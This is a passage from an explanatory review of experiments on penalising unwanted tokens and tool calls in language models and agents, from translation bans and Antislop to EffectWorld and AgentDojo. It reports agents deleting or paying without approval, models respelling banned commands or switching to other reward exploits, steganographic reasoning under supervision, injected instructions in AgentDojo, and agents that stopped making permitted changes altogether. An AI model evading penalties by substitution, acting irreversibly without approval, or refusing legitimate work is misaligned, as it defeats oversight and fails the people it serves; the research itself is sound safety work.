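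The team compared three ways to enforce the list. As the model translates, it keeps several partial translations, and *beam filtering* discards any that completes a forbidden word. An optional threshold exempts words to which the model gave a high probability. The *score penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from a forbidden word's score, so the model can still choose the word if no alternative scores close to it. For *learned constraints*, the researchers appended the list to the English sentence and trained the model on examples whose correct translation contained none of the listed words.

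Like a denylist, beam filtering and the score penalty don't change the model's weights. Learned constraints do, so they are closer to a training penalty. They still differ from one because the model learns only from good translations and the ban is part of its input.

In a paraphrasing test, the researchers forbade the content words of the model's first translation and asked for a different one. The strictest beam filter let through only 9% of the forbidden words, but it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 46.5 to 8.7. A mild score penalty removed about a quarter of the forbidden words and lowered BLEU only to 46.0.

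Learned constraints had the best BLEU scores on a second task, correcting a first draft. To simulate a user marking the mistakes, the researchers forbade every word that appeared in the draft but not in a human translation. On a set of news articles, 9% of the forbidden words reappeared in the output in exactly the forbidden form, but the figure rose to 34% when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form before counting. So for about a quarter of the forbidden words, the model had kept the word and changed its ending.

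One sentence in the paper, about a musician from Pittsburgh, had eight forbidden words. Four reappeared with a different ending, one reappeared with a different spelling, and three were replaced by real synonyms. In another sentence, a quotation mark before a forbidden word changed how the tokenizer split it, so the list no longer matched and the same word got through. This could easily happen with commands too, since shell arguments are often quoted.

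As a remedy, Jon and colleagues trained a second model on lists of word stems, the part that a word's different forms share. The gap between the two counts narrowed from 25 points to 17, at the cost of a drop in BLEU from 38.5 to 36.9. The authors call this a partial success, but the counts themselves are less encouraging:

| Lists used in training and testing | Forbidden word returned in the exact form | Forbidden word returned in any form |
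|---|---|---|
| Exact forms | 9% | 34% |
| Stems | 22% | 39% |

The gap narrowed because the exact forms came back more often. Across all forms, the forbidden words became slightly more common. That total, in the right-hand column, corresponds to the sum over spellings that a developer would care about for commands.

Some of the evasion probably came from the training data. When the human translator had used the same word as the model but with a different ending, the model's version went on the forbidden list and the human's version stayed in the correct answer. Such examples trained the model to keep the word and change its ending. The 25-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen with good examples that avoid the action altogether. But the same problem could arise if a bad command is paired with a "good" one that has the same effect.

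### Antislop

Overused phrases make a lot of machine-written fiction easy to recognise. Google's Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train such phrases out of a model. This method is much closer to a penalty on a command argument than the translation methods are, because it changes the weights to make one token less likely at one position.

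The training data comes from the model's own writing. The model first writes 2,000 stories, and software lists the words and phrases that it overuses most compared with human text. The model then writes again with a program called the Antislop Sampler. When a listed word or phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. Each rollback produces a training example with three parts: the text so far, the rejected token, and several plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

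The loss is called *final token preference optimisation* (FTPO). Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, $r$ for the rejected token and $C$ for the set of alternatives. The lead of an alternative $c$ over the rejected token is $\Delta_c=z_c-z_r$, and the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\log\bigl(1+e^{m-\Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

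The margin $m$ is the lead over the rejected token that each alternative should reach. It defaults to 2 logits, which makes the alternative about seven times as likely as the rejected token. An alternative that trails the rejected token has full weight. Its weight is one half at half the margin and zero at the full margin, where FTPO stops helping it. A bare penalty instead helps the most likely substitute most, as the theory predicts.

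Two further terms hold the model close to its starting point. Let $T$ contain the rejected token and the alternatives, and let $N$ contain the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{T}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\bigl(|z_j-z_j^{\text{ref}}|-\tau,\,0\bigr)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{N}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\bigl(z_j-z_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2$$

The logits of tokens in $T$ can change by up to $\tau$ (0.5 in the published configuration) without penalty, and the loss penalizes changes beyond that with a weight of 0.05. For all other tokens, it penalizes any change, with a weight of 0.4. Both terms compare logits because a penalty on changes in probability would put pressure on unrelated tokens.

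Paech and colleagues trained models from three families, and also trained Gemma with DPO on the same pairs. In the table, suppression is the percentage drop in how often the listed patterns appear. GPT-5 scored writing quality. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the untrained model set at 100.

| Model and training | Listed patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Diversity |
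|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, untrained | | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2, untrained | | 0% | 72.9 | 100 |
| FTPO | 1,000 | 89.5% | 74.6 | 102 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | | 0% | 64.3 | 100 |
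| FTPO | 1,000 | 66.4% | 63.2 | 100 |

Tuning explains some of DPO's poor results. With $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 1.0, DPO lost less than 1% in quality, but it then suppressed only 74.7% of a 1,000-item list, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

Simple token bans did far worse. A ban blocks the first token of a listed word, so if the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", the ban also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned, the quality score fell to 28. The sampler avoids this by acting only after the whole phrase appears, and it removed every listed pattern without hurting the writing. However, it cut generation speed by 69–96%.

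The team also trained Gemma with parts of the loss changed:

| Setting | Suppression | Writing quality | Average change in the rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No pull on tokens in $T$ | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Strong pull on tokens in $T$ | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With a margin of 16, the push almost never switches off, which effectively removes the safeguard. The model collapsed into repeating single words. Its 98% suppression is the highest in the table because text that repeats one word rarely contains a cliché.

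### Where substitution is the failure

Antislop works as intended when a princess is called Nadia instead of Elara. But a penalty on a dangerous command argument fails if the model substitutes something else with the same effect, because that effect is what the developer was trying to prevent.

Suppose a developer applies this method to the earlier example, in which Ana's agent has written `rm` and the penalised token is `-rf`. The software would collect the plausible alternatives automatically, and the most plausible one is `-r`. For a rough idea of the result, take the average logit changes from the default run above, which were −3.93 for rejected tokens and +1.23 for alternatives, and hold all other logits fixed. The starting probabilities are the same invented ones as before:

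| Continuation | Before | All four alternatives listed | Only "stop and ask" listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-rf` | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| `-r` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| `-fr` | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| `-i` | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Stop and ask | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| **Recursive deletion** | **0.85** | **0.63** | **0.40** |

When the alternatives are chosen automatically, the agent almost stops using the penalised spelling but still deletes recursively 63% of the time, about as often as with a perfect filter on the string. Listing only the question as an alternative works better, but `-r` still becomes more likely because the loss holds its logit in place while the logit of `-rf` falls. A developer who borrows this loss therefore has to check what each alternative does when it runs. That check isn't needed when the Antislop software is used on ordinary text.

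The suppression score has the same limitation because it counts only listed strings. If "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice hardly louder than a breath", the score would show complete suppression. Paech and colleagues don't report how often such near-copies appeared, though according to a comment in their configuration file, extra rounds catch slop that emerges after the first ban. Diversity stayed close to its original level under FTPO, so the model probably didn't start overusing a handful of new phrases, but the stories could still have expressed the same clichés in different words.

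To limit damage, the Antislop team trained only the last five layers and the output matrix of Gemma, and only the output matrix of Llama. The earlier layers, where a feature shared by different spellings would most likely form, stayed frozen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can remove a string and leave nearly everything else intact, but it doesn't show whether a penalty that reaches every layer would also weaken the model's representation of what the string means.

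### The same loss aimed at a behaviour

A later use of FTPO gives some grounds for optimism. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), from the small-language-model developer Liquid AI, applies it to reasoning models that repeat the same passage until they run out of space. The company looked for passages that repeated at least four times over at least 60 characters. It then penalised the token that started the first repeat and favoured up to 20 alternatives at the same position.

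The score this time was the share of answers that got stuck repeating themselves, whatever the words. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, a token-level loss removed most of this behaviour. The share fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B.

The data probably explains much of the difference from Antislop. The detector selected examples by behaviour, so the penalised tokens varied widely, and the most common one, "the", made up only 11% of them. Almost any other continuation gets the model out of a loop, so redistribution helps here, as it did in mathematics. Training also changed the network's attention and feed-forward parts, so it had more scope to change general behaviour.

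Even so, some substitution occurred. Liquid AI found that after one round other tokens could start loops elsewhere, and it recommends further rounds to target them. Training longer within a round often made things worse and created new loops.

### Conveying a meaning without its words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess, but may not use five forbidden words that would make guessing easy. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play with 194 Italian cards. With this setup, researchers can measure separately whether the models avoided the forbidden words and whether they conveyed the meaning.

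The researchers tried several kinds of ban. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt. Two others blocked whole word families as the model wrote. An advance ban removed every token that could belong to a word with a forbidden stem, while a running ban let the model finish a word, compared its stem with the list and backed up if it matched. For Gemma-3-4B, the team also tried steering, which pushes the model's internal activations away from features associated with the forbidden words. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed all the rules:

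| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Advance ban on word families | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Running ban on word families | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | | |

The bans on word families almost eliminated the forbidden words. In most of the remaining failures, the models wrote the target word itself, which breaks the rules of the game, though neither the prompt nor the list of forbidden words ruled it out. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did this in 17.5% of descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% when the prompt contained the instruction. Developers who ban several roundabout ways to delete a folder but forget the direct one could run into the same problem.

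Much of the meaning survived the bans. The researchers showed Gemma-3-4B each description and checked whether the target word was among its ten most likely guesses. For Gemma's own descriptions, it was 24.7% of the time with no ban, 17.5% with the advance ban and 11.3% with the instruction. People also guessed the target more often under the word-family bans (38%) than under the instruction (23%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking a word forces the model to paraphrase more precisely, while an instruction makes it vague. People guessed far more of the words, 85% to 95%, from descriptions written by other people.

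The bans also did some damage. One card's forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the advance ban blocked 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated. Across all methods, about 16% of the descriptions that the researchers checked by hand were nonsensical or unrelated to the target. This problem should be smaller under the running ban, which blocks a token only after a real violation. Of the steered descriptions that people saw, 45% switched into another language.

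Something similar happens when models can't use words that signal reconsideration. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about thirty other words in two small reasoning models. The models could still check and revise their work. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school arithmetic. The 1.5-billion-parameter model coped less well, and Yu and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ways to phrase the same step. If they are right, today's much larger models should find substitutes even more easily, but two small models are weak evidence for a trend.

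*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a prompt told an AI companion not to write poetically and named the words to avoid. Those words became at least nine times rarer, but the poetic style partly remained. The study covers one open-weight model.

These bans all work through prompts or at run time and leave the weights unchanged, so they show that models can replace forbidden words but not that training teaches them to. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning replaced penalised strings in their reasoning and kept solving the task by the same method.

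How far these results apply to Ana's agent depends on why it deleted the folder. A Taboo description has to evoke the target, and a hard problem often needs a second look, so in those tasks the model still has a reason to replace whatever the ban removed. Clearing out old build files doesn't require deleting the customer records. If the agent merely picked the wrong folder name, nothing in the task favours finding another way to delete them, and substitution may be weaker than in these experiments. If deleting `data` helped the agent finish, for example by freeing space on a full disk, it still has a reason to delete the folder after the penalty, and these experiments are a better guide.

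## Experiments that penalise bad tool calls

To find out what a penalty teaches an agent, researchers have to train a model against bad tool calls and then test it on others. The closest controlled experiment so far uses EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop that Kovalenko and Redchych published in October 2026. They used the losses described earlier to penalise thousands of bad turns in a small model, then tested it on tools it had not seen in training.

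### Tools that declare their effects

The office assistant in EffectWorld has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Every tool carries a declaration that the model doesn't normally see. It lists the tool's effect, the records that the tool reads and changes, and whether a second identical call would change anything more. (Moving an event to Friday twice is harmless, but sending an email twice isn't.) Each of the four effects has its own rule of conduct:

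| Effect | In the office | In the shop | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (only computes) | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Estimate a delivery date | Don't call it for a value you already have |
| Read | Find events | Search products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write (correctable) | Move an event | Add an item to the cart | Read the record before changing it |
| Destructive (irreversible) | Delete an event, send an email | Pay, cancel an order, refund | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

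A program called the replay verifier checks the model's conduct by executing the calls from a finished run again on a fresh copy of the world and comparing them with the declarations. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal, gives the user the facts they asked for, changes nothing else, and obeys the safety rules. These rules forbid irreversible calls without approval, duplicated writes, and changes to records that the model hasn't read. The model's standing instructions include policies that cover them. No language model judges the result, and a scripted user gives every model the same answer to the same question.

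Using the verifier is much better than counting forbidden phrases, because the verifier would still record a violation if a model stopped deleting events with one tool but deleted them without approval through another.

Kovalenko and Redchych test on three sets of tasks. The test split has 498 tasks of the nine kinds used in training. The hard split has 775 tasks in the same office, with six distracting extra tools and eight new kinds of request, such as replying to someone who never wrote. The shopping split has 547 tasks and 17 tools, none of which shares a name, an argument or a type of record with the office tools.

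### Nineteen kinds of bad turn

Each penalty needs a conversation so far and a pair of next turns, one good and one bad. The bad turns fall into 19 classes.

| Group | Classes of bad turn |
|---|---|
| Wrong call | Wrong tool; invented tool; missing argument; wrong argument value; wrong argument type |
| Wrong format | Referring to another call's result when the setting doesn't allow it |
| Calling too much | Calling a tool when the request needs none |
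| Calling too little | Answering without looking anything up; claiming a change that never happened; guessing missing information; refusing |
| Unsafe effect | Irreversible action without approval; duplicated write; changing a record without reading it |
| Waste | Looking up a known value; repeating a read; reading something never used; making single calls where one batch call would do; spreading calls over too many turns |

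Thirteen of the classes come from rules that each spoil a good turn in one specific way. For example, the rule for unapproved deletions replaces the turn in which the agent asks the user with the deletion itself. The five kinds of waste come from an optimiser, a program that strips needless calls from a long-winded run and replays the shorter version to confirm that it ends in the same state. The refusal pairs come from public training data and match a good turn that calls a tool with a bad turn that gives a stock reply such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". One kind of waste, spreading calls over too many turns, never produced a pair, so the models trained on 18 classes and about 7,600 pairs.

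As with `rm -r data`, the good turn determines where the penalised span starts. If an argument value is wrong, the span covers little more than that value. If the agent should have asked first, the turns differ almost from the start, because the bad turn opens with a tool call and the good turn with a sentence. The refusal pairs differ at the same position but penalise the sentence and favour the call, so the two classes push the model in opposite directions. Refusal was the largest class, with 13% of the pairs, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model followed it and favoured the call.

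### Four runs from one starting point

The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on good office runs mixed with public tool-use examples, training only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model. Fine-tuning raised success on the test split from 53% to 99%.

Four runs continued from that adapter for 300 steps each. The control trained only on good examples. The other three each added unlikelihood, NPO or DPO on the pairs and kept ordinary good examples in half of their batches. The amount of positive data was the same in all four, so any difference from the control should come from the penalties. The DPO run matches the control slightly less closely because it gives the ordinary loss on the good turn a lower weight. Two further unlikelihood runs tested the refusal pairs, one by leaving them out and the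 other by using only them.

| Run | Success, hard split | Success, shop | Unapproved irreversible calls, shop | Shop tasks with unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuned starting point | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
| Control | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 | 2.6% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |
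| Unlikelihood without refusal pairs | 78.7% | 66.0% | 23 | |
| Unlikelihood with only refusal pairs | 78.7% | 87.8% | 16 | |

These figures are for the mode in which one turn may contain several linked calls. On the familiar test split, every run stayed at 99% or above, so a developer who tested only on that split would have missed the drops elsewhere. On the hard split, the penalties lowered scores by 2.6 to 3.9 points. In the shop, unlikelihood lowered them by 20.8 points, DPO by 16.6 and NPO by 12.4.

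The penalties also failed to fix the mistakes they were aimed at. In one kind of task in the hard split, which is close to Ana's problem, two calendar events have the same title and only the date shows which one the user means. The training pairs included wrong argument values, so a penalty on an argument ought to help here. The control succeeded 62% of the time, DPO 52%, NPO 55% and unlikelihood 48%. With 29 such tasks the drops may be noise, but there is no sign of an improvement. When two contacts shared a first name and the agent should have asked which one the user meant, every run scored zero.

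### Harmless look-alikes

In the shop, success rates fell most where a harmless action resembled a penalised one. One penalised class of waste is handling items one at a time when a batch call exists, and after unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a cart fell from 96% to 30%. Telling the user that a product doesn't exist looks a bit like the penalised answers that skip a tool call, and success at this fell from 72% to 28% under unlikelihood and to 46% under NPO. In the office, unlikelihood cut success on requests about a missing event from 100% to 60%.

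The penalties applied to office turns and public examples, but they also changed what the model did with shopping tools whose names it had never seen in training. This doesn't look like string aversion in its simplest form, because something more general than a string must have changed. But the change depended more on the outward form of the penalised turns than on how harmful they were. For Ana, the equivalent would be an agent that learns from `rm -r data` to be clumsy with every folder, including `build`.

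The refusal pairs gave the clearest case of a penalty on wording that also changed the underlying behaviour. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the models on 240 prompts from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test, in which none of the available functions fits the request and the model should call nothing. The control got 77.5% of these right, while the model trained with unlikelihood on the refusal pairs alone got 36.2%. The training targeted unjustified refusals but also reduced justified ones.

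This class may have generalised so widely because the penalty falls where the model is deciding whether to call a tool. Another possible explanation is that half of this run's batches also rewarded tool calls, since the good turn in every refusal pair is one. A control trained on those calls without the penalty would separate the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't include one.

### Payments without permission

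If penalties on unapproved deletions and emails only teach a model to avoid the names of office tools, they should not reduce unapproved payments in a shop. The control model made 24 unapproved irreversible calls in the shop, the models trained with unlikelihood and NPO made 16 each, and the model trained with DPO made 5. At first sight, the effect of all three penalties carried over to the shop.

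The two extra unlikelihood runs undermine this interpretation for unlikelihood. Without the refusal pairs, the model still trained on every pair about unapproved actions, yet the count was 23, close to the control's 24. When the model trained on *only* the refusal pairs, which contain no such actions, the count was 16. So the drop from 24 to 16 can't be attributed to the penalties on destructive calls. It isn't obvious why penalising refusals would make a model ask before paying, and the result may be chance.

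Chance could explain this result, because the counts vary so much. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the NPO run with a different random seed, the model made 53 unapproved calls instead of 16. They also repeated the control and unlikelihood runs, but not the DPO run.

The DPO count of 5 is therefore the best evidence in EffectWorld against pure string aversion. The shopping tools share no names or arguments with the penalised office tools, so learning only to avoid strings should not have changed the model's behaviour there. The DPO model also made no safety violations on the hard split. But it completed far fewer of the shopping tasks, and an agent that seldom reaches payment has fewer chances to pay without asking. The original model made only 7 unapproved calls before any training, so DPO may have restored some of the caution that fine-tuning had removed. The result also comes from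 a single run. DPO probably taught something broader than names, but with a larger drop in task completion than most developers would accept.

Unlikelihood performed worse than would be expected from its count of 16. In 20.7% of shopping tasks it changed something the user hadn't asked about, compared with 5.9% for the control. On the hard split it committed 0.043 safety violations per task, compared with 0.004 for the control, or roughly 33 violations against 3 over the whole split. The training pairs had penalised all three types of violation counted here.

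Paying without asking and deleting without asking have different effects and share only the rule that the agent should ask first. Generalising from one to the other is harder than generalising from `rm -r data` to `rm --recursive data`, so a penalty could fail to carry over to payments in the shop and still cover every way of deleting a folder. EffectWorld leaves this open because it doesn't test whether a model that has learned to avoid a call makes the same call in another form. It also uses models of at most 4 billion parameters, compares the penalties on only one of them, and has no shell. Its scripted user approves every proposal it recognises, including proposals to act on the wrong thing, which makes asking safer for the agent than it would be in real life.

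### A habit attached to tool names

Before any penalties were applied, the fine-tuned starting point made 24 unapproved irreversible calls in the shop, compared with 7 for the original model. On the office test split, the original model made 94 such calls in 498 tasks, and a first version of the fine-tuning removed all of them. The instructions to confirm irreversible actions were the same in the office and the shop, but the fine-tuned models paid without asking in about half or more of the 28 shop tasks that involved buying something.

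Kovalenko and Redchych think the model learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Good examples of an agent asking before it calls `delete_event` could teach either "ask before irreversible actions" or "ask before `delete_event`", and both lessons produce the same behaviour on the office tasks. The model never saw the declared effects, which might have pointed it to the first lesson. Three other small models showed the same pattern. They made 1, 2 and 2 unapproved calls in the shop before fine-tuning, and 45, 6 and 39 after it.

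To loosen the link, the researchers retrained the original model with two changes to the training data. They added each tool's effect to the description the model reads, and they used two sets of synonyms to rename the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unapproved calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19. The share of purchases made after approval rose from 32% to 50%, which is more encouraging, but the drop in safety violations per task wasn't statistically significant. Because the researchers made both changes at once, they can't tell which one helped. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two sets of names in a third of the examples were too few, and suggest renaming every tool in every example.

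Good examples can therefore tie caution to a name even without a penalty. If a developer penalises one shell command and adds good examples of the agent asking before running it, both the penalty and the examples could tie the agent's caution to the command's name rather than to the action.

### A falling loss that hid a broken model

The results above come from the second attempt. In the first attempt, every penalised model did worse than its control. Their success rate in the shop ranged from 15.9% to 65.1%, against 80.3% for the control. Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to three faults in how they had set up the losses.

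The first fault was that the penalised span ran to the end of the bad turn. It included the closing tag and the end-of-turn marker, so the models learned not to close their calls.

The second was in the scale of the NPO and DPO losses. Both should sum the tokens' log-probabilities, but the code averaged them and kept $\beta$ at 0.1. With the sum, NPO's push falls to about a tenth of its initial strength once the log-probability of the whole span has dropped by 30 nats. (Each nat lost makes text about 2.7 times less likely.) With the average, the push doesn't weaken that much until the drop reaches 30 nats per token. The models did end up about 30 nats per token below the reference.

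The third fault was that the researchers used the original model as the reference for the bad turns when they should have used the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had already lowered the log-probability of the bad spans by about 7 nats per token, so a correctly scaled loss would have started pushing against a ten-token span at roughly 0.2% of its full strength. Averaging happened to hide this because it left the push at about two thirds of full strength, so the training seemed to be working.

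The training curves looked excellent throughout. The penalty term went to zero, as it should when the bad turns become rare, but it doesn't measure whether other turns have broken. When the models acted on the held-out tasks, the NPO model broke down into repeated tokens on 48% of the hard split, and the NPO and DPO models left between 29% and 68% of their tool calls unclosed. A penalty on a shell argument could fail in the same way, removing `rm -r data` from the output because the agent can no longer finish a command.

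### Penalties on an agent's own forbidden calls

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, got much better results by taking the bad examples from the model's own misbehaviour, training Qwen3-8B on its failures in AgentDojo. This is a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email telling it to send money. A program checked every call against a written policy, which allowed payments, for example, only to recipients the user had named or already dealt with.

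In the first of two training stages, the model learned from its own successful runs that contained no forbidden call. The second stage used DPO on only 113 pairs, each comparing such a run with one that broke the policy, cut off right after the turn containing the first forbidden call. On new tasks, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 28.8% after the first stage and 10.3% after the second. It was 31.9% in a control that used failed runs without forbidden calls as the bad examples, so the gain came from showing the model its violations.

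One plausible reason the penalties helped here and not in EffectWorld is that Yu's bad examples were things the model actually did. EffectWorld's came from rules and an optimiser, and fine-tuning had made most of them unlikely before the penalties began. The theory predicts that penalising something already rare achieves little and mostly disturbs the other options.

Yu also tested the distinction that matters to Ana, using 41 situations from the training tasks in which the agent could call the same tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. The agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them before training and in none afterwards. Permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. Some of these situations had also appeared in the bad training examples, but a 4-billion-parameter model with no such overlap also made no forbidden calls after training.

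The averages hide differences between tools. The trained 8B model made ten permitted calls, all of them payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event in these situations, even when the policy allowed it. On new travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar events altogether, and its success on tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. It had therefore learned to avoid particular targets when using some tools, but to avoid other tools entirely.

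Yu's explanation is that a model can learn the boundary only if it sees both proper and improper uses of a tool. The safe training runs contained no proper uses of the bank's payment tool, and on new tasks permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per hundred runs (some of the lost payments were to the attacker, which the policy checker had missed). But the agent also dropped calendar events, which had 25 proper uses. Seeing both kinds of use is probably necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough. In a separate test on airline bookings, DPO on policy violations led the agent to make no changes of any kind in 60 conversations.

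Where the cut falls also seems to matter. When Yu cut the same bad runs at a random turn, 16.9% of new runs contained a forbidden call, compared with 9.2% for the matching training run with the usual cut. The agent also made fewer permitted calls in the 41 situations. Each comparison rests on a single training run, and the uncertainty range for the difference in forbidden calls just reaches zero.

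Tool names mattered here too. Yu trained a model on banking and travel and tested it on the office tasks, which have their own policy. The share of runs with a forbidden call was 16.7%, against 34.8% for the original model and 28.8% after the first stage of training alone. Most of the improvement was in the two tools that the office shares with the travel tasks:

| Office tool | Present in training | Runs with a forbidden call, before | After |
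|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Create a calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Delete an email | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete a file | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The last two rows each cover only a handful of runs, so the rise in forbidden file deletions may be due to chance. Still, these results give little reason to expect that penalising an agent for a bad payment will make it more careful with files.

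Yu's banking tasks also come close to testing substitution, since the agent can misdirect money by sending a payment now, scheduling one for later, or altering one already scheduled. On new tasks, forbidden calls to these three tools fell from 91.1, 20.0 and 8.9 per hundred runs to zero, so the agent didn't switch from one to another. However, the policy checker covered all three tools during training, so none was held out.

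### Shell commands and second spellings

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a working Linux system. Rules flag destructive commands, such as `rm -rf` or one that drops a database, and the training penalises the tokens of each flagged command. The trained model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on task completion. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become passive. Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result doesn't show that a competent agent would stay competent under the penalty. When Li and Shi used the penalty with no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

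Unlike a fixed list of bad examples, the penalties in this setup apply to whatever the agent writes at that stage of training. If it switches from `rm -rf` to `rm -r`, the new command is penalised too, provided the rules recognise it. The agent can keep issuing destructive commands without penalty only by using spellings that the rules miss, and a count of flagged commands would miss those too. The sixfold drop is therefore good evidence that flagged commands became rare, but weaker evidence that destructive actions in general did.

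The most direct check for respelling comes from a ban at run time. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why small agents repeat calls that have just failed. In 24 simulated office tasks, 31% of the failed actions of a model with half a billion parameters were exact copies of an earlier failure. When Gumaan blocked the text of every failed call, exact copies fell to 8%. The rate was still 8% when calls that differed only in spacing or in the order of their named arguments were also counted as repeats, so the model had switched to different calls rather than rewriting the old ones.

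This result is mildly reassuring for Ana if the agent deleted `data` by mistake, because a failed call is also a mistake that nothing in the task rewards. But the experiment covers only the simplest kind of respelling and didn't change the model's weights. A tiny model choosing among twelve tools may also have few likely alternative spellings, whereas `-rf`, `-r` and `-fr` are all familiar in the shell. The outcome can also be different when the banned behaviour is rewarded. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (2026)*, a model that had learned to cheat on its reward switched to the one exploit that still worked after the researchers had closed two others.

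Research on outdated code comes closest to penalising a model for using one name and then counting how often it uses another name for the same operation. Developers of programming libraries sometimes replace a function and ask people to stop using the old one. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, `torch.linalg.norm` replaces `torch.norm`, and both measure the size of a vector or matrix. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, used eight methods, including NPO and DPO, to make three small code models forget such old names. They worked with 145 replacements in eight Python libraries and kept only pieces of code where the model wrote the old name. Afterwards they measured how often the models used the old name, the new name and other functions.

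The methods that suppressed the old names most also did the most damage to the rest of the model's code. NPO and DPO did less damage but left more of the old names in place. Gradient difference, which lowers the likelihood of the unwanted code and trains normally on code worth keeping, had the best balance. It suppressed the old names effectively and preserved the new ones better than most methods did.

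This is the desired result for a library update. If the old name were a dangerous command and the new name its equivalent, the same result would be string aversion. It shows that training can make one name rare while another name for the same operation stays in use, at least in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and where the surrounding code still requires that operation. Suppression alone doesn't explicitly guide the model to the right replacement, so *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs (2026)* adds a loss term that favours the new name over the old.

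Nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on an agent's harmful calls.

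## Measurements of trained models: does caution follow words or effects?

AI companies train their models in many stages and publish only some of the details, so outsiders usually can't tell which stage taught a finished model to refuse a request. Measurements of these models show which words, requests and kinds of output trigger caution, but not that a token-level penalty caused the pattern. They do cover larger models than the experiments on penalised tool calls, and they test the refusals produced by ordinary safety training.

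### Words that trigger refusals

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words affect refusal in eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They paired 24 alarming words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass", and added every word to the end of each of 96 prompts. Crossing all the prompts with all the pairs let them separate the influence of the word from that of the prompt. For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, let $D_{pw}$ be the difference between the model's internal states with the alarming word and with the neutral one, just before it starts its answer. Then

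$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

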